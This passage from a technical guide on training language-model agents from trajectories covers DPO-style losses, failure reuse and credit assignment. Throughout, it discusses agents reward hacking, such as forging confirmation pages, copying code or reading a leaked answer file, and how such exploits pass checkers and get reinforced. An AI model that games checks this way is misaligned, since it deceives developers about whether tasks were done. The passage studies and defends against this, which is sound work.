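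**Model judges** can recognize an exploit that nobody wrote a rule for. By having AI agents review their recorded trajectories, He and colleagues found several examples of reward hacking. In *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026), a study of exploits by coding agents, panels of model judges agreed with human reviewers 87.8% of the time, though they sometimes misread complex commands. If a judge missed 12.2% of exploits and rejected 12.2% of legitimate passes, exploits in the opening example would fall from 29% of all passes to about 5% of those the judge kept. On the harder task, exploits would still make up 18% of the passes it kept. *Shortcutting the Fix* also found that telling agents to write original solutions greatly reduced exploits, but the instruction does not replace a sealed sandbox.

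**A second checker** is useful only if it relies on different evidence from the first. For Claw-Anything, Zhang and colleagues began requiring proof from the tools' output, so an agent could no longer earn credit just by claiming to have done something. To catch the copying in CodeWorld, a second checker would have needed evidence of where the code came from.

### Repeated runs as a test for luck

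An agent that passes a task by chance should have trouble doing it again. If it succeeds with probability 0.1, it will pass three times in a row only once in 1,000 tries. With *c* successes in *n* runs, the usual estimate of the probability that *k* runs all succeed is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Seven successes in ten runs, for example, give an estimate of 35/120, or 29%, for three successes in a row.

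A single success can be weak evidence that an agent does a task reliably. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an agent built on GPT-5 that attempted each OSWorld desktop task ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. The other roughly 42% of tasks had mixed results, so a developer who ran each of them once could have recorded either a success or a failure.

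Some of this inconsistency came from ambiguous instructions rather than luck, because an agent could choose a reasonable interpretation that the checker did not accept. After Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state the criteria for success, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent solved in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Removing the randomness from the model's choice of words made two smaller models more consistent but a third less consistent.

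Consistency does not prove that a success is sound either. In the laptop shop, the agent that buys the first result will pass every time as long as the order of the listings stays the same, and the forged confirmation page will work every time too. Repeated runs reveal a lucky success only if whatever the agent was lucky about can change between runs. Even changes irrelevant to the task can matter. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues altered such details of the desktop, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. Shuffling the laptop listings would test more directly whether the shopping agent had succeeded by luck.

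A rare success on a hard task may be the most useful example in the collection, so discarding every success that the agent can't repeat would be a mistake. Many developers deliberately look for such tasks. In one study, He and colleagues ran each candidate task four times, removed those that the agent always solved, and kept those with mixed results, along with some that it always failed. This is a reasonable way to find tasks that the agent can still learn from, but it also lets in tasks that the agent passes only by luck. A task with a 10% chance of a lucky pass in each run would show mixed results about a third of the time. Repeated runs are therefore better for deciding which successes to examine than for rejecting them automatically.

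### How many passes to read by hand

Whatever screens a developer uses, someone should read a sample of the trajectories that remain. As with hand-grading the checker, finding no exploits in 60 passes only puts the exploit rate below about 5%, so a training set of 10,000 passes could still contain up to 500 exploits. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 clean passes. Even perfect screening can fail to stop a model from learning to hack.

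These limits apply to the average over the whole training set. A random sample can easily miss a leak that affects only a few tasks, so it is sensible to read extra passing attempts from tasks the agent rarely solves and tasks where its success rate has suddenly jumped.

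## Contrasting whole trajectories

After screening, the developer has a set of trusted successes and, on hard tasks, far more failures. One failure is the laptop attempt, in which the agent took five correct actions and then wrongly selected 8 GB. The developer can discard this trajectory, train only on its good turns, look for a point in it from which the agent can still succeed, relabel it as a success at a different task, or pair it with a success.

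### Using a failure on its own

Discarding failures can waste most of the data. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, worked with a public collection of about 25,000 programming trajectories, 61% of which had failed. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model to imitate different samples from it and tested each version on SWE-bench Verified:

| Trajectories imitated | Tasks solved |
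|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failures | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successes | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures, without the harmful turns in the failures | 32.2% |

The model trained to imitate only failed attempts came within 2.4 points of the one trained to imitate only successful ones, so a strong model's failed attempts contain much that is worth copying. Slinko and colleagues read 20 trajectories by hand and classed at most 24% of the steps in the failed ones as mistakes.

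The last row is their method. A critic model, Claude 4 Sonnet, labels each turn of a failed trajectory as good, unnecessary or harmful. Training then ignores the harmful turns when computing the loss (the number that training reduces) but leaves them in the text that the model reads. The model can therefore learn how to recover from a mistake without learning to make it. The gain over training on successes alone is small, at 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). On 444 turns that people had labeled, the critic found only 28% of the harmful ones, and about 40% of the turns it called harmful were not. Filtering the successes too lowered the result to 29.4%, possibly because the critic removed too many good turns.

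*Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (Lan, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent on parts of an expert model's failed trajectories. The expert, GPT-4, completed only about 35% of the paper's WebShop tasks, but it often made useful moves before it failed, such as going to the next page of results when everything on the first was too expensive. The method starts the agent from several intermediate states of a failed expert trajectory. If the agent succeeds from a state, it learns the expert's actions up to that state and its own actions after it. If it succeeds from one state but fails from the next one tested, the expert probably made a mistake in between, and the method searches for a successful run that recovers from it.

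A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters reached 58.4% on WebShop this way, against 53.6% for rejection-sampling fine-tuning with the same number of attempts per task. Adding trajectories from the weaker GPT-3.5 raised the result to 62.0%, but this used nearly twice as many attempts. The method needs an environment that can restart from any state, such as a simulated shop, so it usually won't work on a live website.

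Relabeling keeps the trajectory and changes the instruction. The laptop failure is a good demonstration of "buy this model with 8 GB of memory", but not a safe one of "buy the cheapest laptop with 8 GB", because the agent had filtered for 16 GB and never saw the other laptops. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) therefore requires the observations to support every claim in the new instruction, and requires two different language models to accept it. The models accepted 2,144 of 3,000 failed WebArena trajectories, and human raters found 2.9% of a sample of the accepted ones invalid.

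AgentHER raised success rates over training on successes alone by 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points on WebArena tasks kept out of training, and by 7.6 to 11.4 points on ToolBench, a collection of tasks that require calling programming interfaces. Part of the gain seems not to depend on which instructions are attached to the failures. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved 17.8% of the WebArena tasks after training on successes alone, 20.4% when Ding attached random instructions to the failures, and 26.5% with AgentHER.

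*ReflectRL* (2026) uses failures in a similar way outside agent training. It gives the model an expert's failed solutions to reasoning problems to reflect on rather than imitate.

Leaving the click on 8 GB out of the loss keeps the agent from learning it, but doesn't make the agent less likely to click there if it already has the habit. Correcting the habit requires a comparison with something better.

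### From a pair to a loss

Song and colleagues derive their loss from the usual goal of reinforcement learning, which is to earn as much reward as possible without moving too far from a reference model:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(u,e)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(e\mid u)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(e\mid u)\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward for trajectory *e* on instruction *u*, and the reference model stays frozen. The second term measures how far the two models' probabilities have drifted apart, and a larger β makes drifting more costly. The model that best meets this goal takes the reference model's probability for each trajectory and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward:

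$$\pi^*(e\mid u)=\frac{1}{Z(u)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(e\mid u)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(u,e)}{\beta}\right)$$

The partition function *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it is a sum over every possible trajectory. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(u,e)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(e\mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e\mid u)}+\beta\log Z(u)$$

The next ingredient is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of comparisons. It sets the probability that the better trajectory (*w*, for winner) beats the worse one (*l*, for loser) to σ(*r*<sub>w</sub> − *r*<sub>l</sub>), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>). Both trajectories follow the same instruction, so the two *Z* terms are equal and the subtraction removes them. With single trajectories instead of pairs, as *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) points out, the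 term would remain and the model would have to learn it. What is left is the DPO loss, with *m* for the margin between winner and loser:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(e_w\mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_w\mid u)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(e_l\mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_l\mid u)}\right]$$

Because a trajectory's probability is a product over its actions, each log-ratio splits into a sum with one term per turn:

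$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(e\mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e\mid u)}=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_j\mid h_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_j\mid h_j)}$$

where *h*<sub>j</sub> stands for everything that came before action *j*. The observations contribute no terms. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, exclude tool output from the loss for this reason. With a check of the final answer as their only signal, they raised a Gemma model that uses a code interpreter from 46.1% to 51.2% on a set of competition mathematics problems.

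The derivation treats the whole trajectory as the agent's choice, which is exact only if the same actions always lead to the same observations. If a shop's stock changes at random, for example, the exact expression has an additional term for the randomness in what the agent sees.

Differentiating the loss gives the direction in which training moves the model:

$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_{j}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^w_j\mid h^w_j)-\sum_{j}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^l_j\mid h^l_j)\right]$$

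The first sum pushes up the probability of every action in the winner, and the second pushes down the probability of every action in the loser. The same factor multiplies both sums, as *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also shows when it separates the two halves of DPO. This factor shrinks as the margin of the whole pair grows. It has no index *j*, so the formula cannot treat a wrong click differently from the correct actions before it.

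### The laptop failure, turn by turn

Suppose the developer pairs the laptop failure with the sound success and sets β to 0.1. At the start of training the agent and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0, σ(0) is 1/2, and every turn has a weight of 0.05. The effect on the failed attempt then depends on how closely the two trajectories match:

| Action in the failure | Correct? | Net push if both attempts begin identically | Push if the search words differ |
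|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Yes | None | Down |
| Filter for 16 GB | Yes | None | Down |
| Sort by price | Yes | None | Down |
| Open the top listing | Yes | None | Down |
| Read the specification | Yes | None | Down |
| Select 8 GB | No | Down | Down |
| Buy | No, with 8 GB selected | Down | Down |

If the first five turns are the same word for word, including the reasoning, training on the winner raises the probability of each turn by exactly as much as training on the loser lowers it. These effects cancel, so only the rest of each attempt contributes to the update. Buying with the preset 16 GB becomes more likely and selecting 8 GB becomes less likely, as the developer wants.

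Agents seldom repeat themselves word for word. If the success began with "16GB laptop" and the failure with "laptop 16 GB", every later action follows a different history, and no terms cancel exactly. Training then lowers the probability of all seven turns in the failure, including the five correct ones. It also raises the probability of similar actions in similar states in the success, which partly offsets this effect, but less so for correct turns that have no counterpart there. If the agent had compared two listings before its wrong click, while the expert opened only one, training on the pair would discourage comparing listings.

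Actions with equal weight can change in probability by different amounts. The slope of an action's log-probability with respect to its score is one minus its probability, so an action that the agent takes almost every time barely changes in probability. Correct actions that the agent takes only some of the time therefore lose more than those it takes reliably.

Over many pairs, a correct action such as reading the specification should appear in both winners and losers, so the updates that encourage and discourage it partly cancel out, while selecting the wrong memory appears mainly in losers. This is probably why contrasting whole trajectories can work at all. But *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, advises against it. The guide reports that it lowers the success rate by about 6.5%, a second-hand figure from work on a method called TGPO.

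### Exploration-based trajectory optimization

Song and colleagues introduced this kind of training for language-model agents in 2024 under the name exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO). It works as follows:

1. Train the model to imitate expert trajectories.
2. Let the resulting agent attempt every training task once.
3. Compare the agent's reward on each task with the expert's. The trajectory with the higher reward becomes the winner and the other the loser, and ties are dropped.
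4. Train on the pairs with the DPO loss, using the agent from the start of this round as the reference model.
5. Return to step 2 with the improved agent.

The expert is usually the winner, but in WebShop an agent that found a perfect match could beat it. This is because some of the demonstrations came from GPT-4, and Song and colleagues kept any of those that scored above 0.7 out of 1.

With Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average WebShop score rose from 63.1 after imitation to 67.4 after ETO. Full successes rose from 33.0% to 37.5%, only nine more of the 200 test tasks, but larger Llama and Mistral models improved by similar amounts. The average score rose most, by 12 points, on the ScienceWorld tasks unlike those in training. The share of those tasks the agent completed rose only from 73.5% to 78.2%, so much of the improvement came from partial credit.

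One example from the ETO paper closely resembles the laptop failure. The instruction asked for a hair growth treatment in the color "3pc" for under $40. The imitation-trained agent found a three-piece set, reasoned that it didn't need to choose an option because the product already matched, and bought it, earning half the reward. After ETO training, the agent clicked the "3pcs" option before buying and earned the full reward.

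Additional rounds of training helped only at first. On WebShop and ScienceWorld, performance improved for two rounds and began to decline after the third. On ALFWorld, where the reward is only pass or fail, the first round helped, but the next two left the agent worse than one trained only by imitation.

The method also failed when Song and colleagues used it alone, without expert demonstrations. They trained the untrained Llama model only on pairs of its own trajectories, and its WebShop score fell from 17.9 to 12.5. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning raised the same model's score to 48.4, and adding ETO after that raised it to 51.2. Comparing two poor attempts can show which is worse, but it doesn't show how to do the task, so the agent needs to gain some competence from imitation first.

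Contrasting single turns was not an easy fix either. Song and colleagues had the agent follow the expert up to some turn, choose its own next action, and play on to the end. They then paired its action with the expert's, using the final rewards to decide which was better. The WebShop score fell to 8.3 with the original training settings and was 62.8 with gentler ones, slightly below imitation. They suspect that the final reward is a poor estimate of the quality of one action, since a good choice followed by a mistake gets a low reward.

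A model that is already competent can generate its own pairs without an expert. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) sample many trajectories per task on games such as twenty questions. The winner is the success with the fewest turns, and the loser is chosen at random from the failures and much slower successes. This produces varied pairs with little effort, but the rule can favor luck, because an agent that guesses the secret word at once beats one that narrows it down carefully.

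### Length and the partition function

The DPO loss adds up one term per turn, so long losing trajectories can dominate it. If a failed agent repeats the same useless click 40 times, training can create a large margin just by making that click less likely. The weight on the whole pair then shrinks before the agent has learned much from the rest of the trajectory.

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, address this with a new loss called DMPO. They also object to the way ETO removes the partition function. If the penalty for drifting applies to each turn separately, every state has its own partition function, and two trajectories that pass through different states don't have the same ones to cancel. DMPO instead penalizes changes in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. This gives a single constant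 *Z* for all states. The constant still enters once per turn, and the winner and loser may differ in length, so Shi and colleagues divide each trajectory's total by its discounted length. The constants then cancel, and the margin becomes

$$m=\beta\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1}\phi(t,T_w)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^w_t\mid s^w_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w_t\mid s^w_t)}-\sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1}\phi(t,T_l)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^l_t\mid s^l_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l_t\mid s^l_t)}\right],\qquad \phi(t,T)=\frac{\gamma^t-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma^T}$$

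Here *s*<sub>t</sub> is the state before action *t*, *T* is the number of turns, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. The weight φ is 1 for the first turn and decreases with each later turn.

The objection about the partition function is weaker than it looks. When actions have fixed consequences and the reward comes only at the end, each state's normalizing term cancels against the one from the turn before, leaving only the first state's term, which both trajectories share. Shi and colleagues themselves call DMPO a good approximation, since no agent can freely choose which states it visits. DMPO is of practical interest more for how it weights the turns.

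That weighting does not help with the laptop failure. With γ at 0.9, the correct search at the start has a weight of 1, while the wrong click on 8 GB, the sixth of seven actions, has a weight of only 0.22. Turns that both attempts share also no longer cancel out. The six-turn success makes reading the specification more likely with a weight of 0.27, but the seven-turn failure makes it less likely with a weight of 0.34, so this correct action becomes slightly less likely overall. DMPO is better suited to trajectories that go wrong early and are mostly noise after that.

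The experiments fit this reading. Shi and colleagues first used losing trajectories that included repeated actions and meaningless words. DMPO beat DPO on WebShop by 66.6 to 64.1 with a Llama model, but lost by 43.3 to 47.4 on familiar ALFWorld tasks. DPO's results also dropped quickly as the losing trajectories got longer, while DMPO's held steady. When they removed the noisy trajectories, DMPO scored 70.1 on WebShop and ETO 69.8, a difference within the noise, though DMPO kept a lead of 72.4 to 68.5 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks. Removing them raised DMPO's WebShop score by 3.5 points, more than its earlier 2.5-point lead over DPO. A developer with long, repetitive failures should probably filter them before considering a change to the loss.

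### Later tests of ETO

Newer studies have used ETO as a baseline, with mixed results. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which proposes training on single decisive turns, applied ETO to an 8-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by browsing the web and using tools. On 103 text-only GAIA questions, the agent trained with ETO scored 38.9%, against 35.9% for the starting model, a difference of about three questions when averaged over three runs. On XBench-DeepSearch, a set of 100 web research tasks, it scored one point below the starting model.

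| Test | Source | Imitation only | With ETO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, average score | Song and colleagues | 63.1 | 67.4 |
| ScienceWorld, unfamiliar tasks, average score | Song and colleagues | 53.0 | 65.0 |
| GAIA, text-only questions | Li and colleagues | 35.9% | 38.9% |
| XBench-DeepSearch | Li and colleagues | 23.0% | 22.0% |
| WebShop, about 11,000 training tasks | Lan and colleagues | 46.4% | 42.0% |
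| WebShop, about 3,000 training tasks | Lan and colleagues | 39.6% | 37.8% |
| ScienceWorld | Lan and colleagues | 61.0% | 57.5% |
| WebArena, 7-billion-parameter model | Ding | 17.8% | 21.0% |
| ToolBench, 7-billion-parameter model | Ding | 61.2% | 64.8% |

Ding found that ETO raised scores by 2.1 to 3.6 points in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, while Lan and colleagues found that it lowered scores in all three of their tests. Lan and colleagues trained a newer model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and made ScienceWorld harder by not letting agents teleport between rooms, so their results are not directly comparable with those of Song and colleagues. Researchers also tend to tune a rival method less carefully than their own. It seems fairer to expect ETO to add about three points on a new task than the twelve it added on ScienceWorld, and a loss is quite possible.

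### How the training goes wrong

Li and colleagues also tracked ETO over several rounds on the easiest GAIA questions. Performance improved at first, but by the third round it had fallen below the starting model's. They attribute the decline to ETO penalizing every turn of a failed trajectory equally, which makes the agent unlearn correct behavior.

Song and colleagues instead attribute the decline in their later rounds to overfitting on a limited set of contrasts, since the expert trajectories never change and the agent explores the same training tasks each time. Either explanation would account for scores that rise and then fall, and neither study distinguishes between them.

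A developer could tell unlearning from overfitting by looking at more than the score. If the agent is unlearning correct turns, it should give them lower probability in familiar states and start failing tasks it used to pass. In the laptop shop, it might stop filtering by memory. If it is overfitting, the margin on the training pairs should keep growing while results on new tasks get worse, and training on additional tasks with new expert trajectories should help. In either case, it is sensible to test on held-out tasks after every round and keep the best version, which will often be the first or second.

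A less obvious problem is that training can make the preferred trajectory less likely. The loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected trajectories, so it can fall while both become less likely. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the sound laptop purchase by 6 and that of the failure by 18. With β at 0.1, the margin rises from 0 to 1.2 and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.26. The sound purchase is now about 400 times less likely, and the lost probability has gone to trajectories outside the pair.

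Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". At the worst point of training, the probability of "No" had fallen from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" had become much more likely. In a larger experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

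The cause is similarity. If the model represents two responses in nearly the same way internally, pushing one down drags the other with it. Razin and colleagues measure this with a score:

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

where each *H* is the sum of the model's internal vectors over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a response. Pairs with a high score contributed most to the displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also reports sharp falls in the probability of both preferred and rejected responses, and likewise blames similar pairs.

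For agents, the best pair for isolating a wrong click is one in which the two attempts are identical up to that click, but pairs that share most of their text may also be the most prone to displacement. The experiments above used chat responses and one-word answers, so it is still uncertain how badly displacement affects long trajectories. It could have contributed to the fall from 17.9 to 12.5 in the self-play run, but Song and colleagues did not report the probabilities needed to tell.

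A developer can easily detect this problem by plotting the log-probabilities of winners and losers separately, instead of only the margin, and checking whether the winners' curve falls. A modest fall may be harmless if the probability moves to equally good trajectories, such as the same purchase with different search words, so the developer should also read what the agent now does on those tasks.

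To counter the fall, Tajwar and colleagues add the ordinary imitation loss on the winner to the DPO loss, with equal weight. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that removing the most similar pairs worked better than adding such a term. The imitation term also makes screening more important. DPO alone teaches the agent to prefer a winner to one particular loser, but the added term directly raises the winner's probability, so the agent learns to forge confirmation pages if the winner did so.

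## When a success says little about the turns in it

Contrasting whole trajectories gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, so a poor turn in a successful attempt usually becomes more likely. If the attempt succeeded by luck, further attempts will tend to correct the error, but if it succeeded through an exploit, they will reinforce it.

### Value, advantage and luck

Suppose an agent must report which of a shop's four warehouses holds a laptop. It can check the shop's stock page, which works 70% of the time and fails when the page is down. It can guess, and be right 25% of the time. Or it can read the answer from a file that the developer left accessible by mistake. This exploit passes the outcome checker 95% of the time, failing only when the file is out of date.

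Leave the exploit aside for now, and let the agent look the answer up in half of its attempts and guess in the other half. The return of an attempt is its total reward, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The value of a state, *V*(*s*), is the average return from that state when the agent behaves as usual. In this case it is 0.475, halfway between 0.70 and 0.25. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average return when the agent first takes action *a* and then behaves as usual. The advantage of the action is the difference between the two:

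$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

Looking the answer up therefore has an advantage of +0.225, and guessing has one of −0.225.

These are averages, and a single attempt also depends on chance. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, split the return of an attempt into three parts. When later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the formula is

$$G=V(s_0)+\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)+\sum_t B(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

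$$B(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})=V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\mid s_t,a_t\right]$$

The first part is the return the agent could expect at the start. The *A* terms are the effect of its actions, or skill, and the *B* terms are the effect of chance, or luck. Each *B* term compares the state the environment produced with the average over the states it could have produced. Pan and Schölkopf derive *B* by imagining a second player, "nature", whose moves decide how the environment responds, and calculating the advantage of those moves. The formula is exact because *A* and *B* for each turn add up to that turn's reward plus the change in value, and over a whole attempt the changes in value add up to minus the starting value.

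For the warehouse question, the split looks like this:

| Attempt | Expected return | Effect of the action | Effect of chance | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks it up, page works | 0.475 | +0.225 | +0.300 | 1 |
| Looks it up, page is down | 0.475 | +0.225 | −0.700 | 0 |
| Guesses right | 0.475 | −0.225 | +0.750 | 1 |
| Guesses wrong | 0.475 | −0.225 | −0.250 | 0 |

The checker reports only the last column.

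Longer attempts are harder to judge because the agent's later choices also affect the return. The formula above counts those choices as skill. But when judging how much credit one turn deserves, everything after it is effectively chance, as Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021) point out in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

### More samples help against luck but not exploits

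Suppose the developer pairs each attempt that looked the answer up with one that guessed, and keeps only the pairs with different outcomes. The lookup succeeds and the guess fails in 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of all pairs. The reverse happens in 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%. The guess is therefore the successful attempt in 12.5% of the pairs the developer keeps (7.5 / 60).

If the exploit takes the place of the guess, it wins 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5% of all pairs and loses 0.70 × 0.05 = 3.5%. It comes out ahead in 89% of the pairs with different outcomes. The next table shows how often the worse action would win a majority vote over several such pairs:

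| Pairs with different outcomes | Guessing beats looking up | The exploit beats looking up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 96.7% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 98.9% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 99.9% |

Collecting more pairs soon removes the effect of luck, because luck is noise. But the exploit really does pass more often than the lookup, so more pairs only strengthen the wrong conclusion that the exploit is better.

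On hard tasks, though, there may not be enough successes to average over. Suppose the agent usually guesses, and a batch of eight attempts contains seven guesses and one lookup. The odds of passing are 1 to 3 for each guess and 7 to 3 for the lookup. If exactly one attempt passes, it is as likely to be a guess as the lookup, because the lookup's odds are seven times those of each guess, but there are seven guesses. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, this attempt would be the only example for its task.

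Many online methods also give extra weight to rare successes. They subtract the batch's average reward from each reward and divide by the standard deviation. A single pass among eight attempts then gets an estimated advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each pass when four of the eight succeed. A success therefore has the most influence on training when it is the only one in its batch, which is also when the developer has the least evidence that it was earned.

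Experiments with faulty checkers show a similar contrast between noise and exploits. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on arithmetic problems and corrupted a perfect checker. Reversing some verdicts at random slowed training but hardly changed the final performance. When the checker instead accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", performance stopped improving at a lower level. When the word was "python", the models learned to write imitation Python code that output an arbitrary number, and the share of correct answers fell to almost zero. Training could collapse even when there were very few wrong passes at the start, so their initial number did not predict the damage.

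Unlike a random checker error, a lucky success gets a correct verdict, but a model can't learn to produce either at will. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such studies, notes, however, that random errors lower final performance too when the training budget is fixed and a penalty keeps the model near its starting point.

### Imitating the highest returns

In return conditioning, a model learns to predict the next action from the current state and the return the attempt went on to earn. After training, the developer specifies a high return, and the model takes the actions that usually preceded high returns in the training data.

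Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how this fails with a simple gambling task. The agent that collected the data chose each of three actions a third of the time. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half of the time, but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The last is also a losing gamble on average. Among the attempts that earned 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took the gamble that can pay 1. A model that imitates these attempts therefore earns

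$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5)\approx-0.17$$

on average, although it could have earned 1 every time. More data would not help, because selecting for a return of 1 removes every attempt in which the gamble lost. In the remaining data, the gamble always wins.

Asking for the highest return can be even worse. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action has a 1% chance of returning 100 and another always returns 10. Only the first action can return 100, so a model told to aim for 100 always chooses it and gets 1 on average.

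Paster and colleagues proved that a return-conditioned agent can reliably reach a target only if knowing that an attempt reached it doesn't change the probabilities of the environment's responses along the way. This condition holds in an environment without randomness, where repeating a successful sequence of actions succeeds again. It fails in the gambling task, because a return of 1 means the gamble succeeded.

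Their remedy, ESPER, replaces each attempt's own return with an average over similar attempts. A neural network sorts the attempts into groups, and training penalizes it if the groupings help to predict the environment's random responses. In the gambling task, each group could contain all the attempts that took the same action, so both gambles would get a negative label and the safe action would get 1. ESPER earned the maximum average of 1.0 on this task, against −0.02 for ordinary return conditioning. On the puzzle game 2048, it scored 0.81 out of 1, against 0.57. But it needs enough similar attempts to average over, and these are hard to collect on tasks the agent seldom solves.

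### Why imitating successes usually helps

These failures may seem to rule out rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which also selects attempts by their results. But it can cope with luck if the checker's criterion matches what the developer wants. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proved that imitating successes is then a cautious way to improve an agent. The proof assumes that

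- every attempt ends in either success or failure
- one fixed agent produced all the attempts
- this agent has some chance of success from every state, however small
- the new agent exactly matches how often each action occurs in successful attempts, which in practice would take unlimited data and a perfect fit.

The environment can be random. By Bayes' rule, the new agent takes action *a* with probability

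$$\pi_+(a\mid s)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}=\pi_0(a\mid s)\left(1+\frac{A(s,a)}{V(s)}\right)$$

where π₀ is the old agent. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely, and the others become less likely.

In the warehouse example, 26% of the successes are lucky guesses. The new agent imitates every success, including the lucky guesses, so it still guesses 26% of the time, but the old agent guessed 50% of the time. The success rate rises from 47.5% to 58.2%.

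Russo also shows that imitating successes gives the largest approximate gain of any update that changes the agent by the same amount, measured by the average squared relative change in the action probabilities (the χ² divergence). To a first approximation, the expected gain is proportional to the average product of two quantities: the relative change in each action's probability, and the action's advantage divided by the value of the state. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this average is at most the product of the two quantities' root-mean-square sizes, and it reaches that limit when they are proportional. The formula above makes them equal, so imitating successes reaches the limit.

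The approximation doesn't account for a changed agent visiting different states. The true success rate still cannot fall, because in every state the new agent's choices are at least as good on average as the old agent's.

How much one round of imitation raises the success rate depends on how strongly the choice of action affects success. Russo measures this by the average of (*A*/*V*)², which he calls action-influence. In the warehouse example it is 0.224, which equals the relative gain from 47.5% to 58.2%. If one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and the agent takes both equally often, one round raises the success rate only from 50% to 50.005%. The method fails here because it barely changes the agent. A developer can detect this without running new attempts by comparing the probabilities of the actions in the successful attempts under the models before and after imitation.

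### Why an exploit breaks the guarantee

The guarantee covers whatever the checker counts as success. If the checker uses a different criterion from the one the developer cares about, the effect on the real objective in a given state is

$$\frac{\text{real gain from imitating passes}}{\text{real gain from imitating true successes}}=\sqrt{\frac{\tilde I}{I}}\times\operatorname{Corr}(A,\tilde A)$$

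Here *I* is the action-influence and *A* is the advantage, both measured by the real criterion. The symbols with a tilde are the same quantities measured by the checker's criterion. The correlation shows whether the two criteria favor the same actions. Luck alone leaves it at 1, because the checker's criterion is still correct, but an exploit can make it negative.

Suppose the agent looks the answer up in 90% of attempts and uses the answer file in the other 10%. The correlation is then −1. After one round of training to imitate its passing attempts, the agent uses the answer file in 13.1% of attempts. The measured pass rate rises from 72.5% to 73.3%, but the share of attempts that complete the task as intended falls from 63% to 60.8%.

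Other improvements can hide the exploit. Suppose the agent looks the answer up in 49% of attempts, guesses in 49% and uses the file in 2%. One round of training nearly doubles the use of the exploit, to 3.9%, and more rounds can increase it further. The agent also guesses less, so its true success rate rises from 47% to 56%, and a developer who tracked only that rate would have no reason to suspect a problem.

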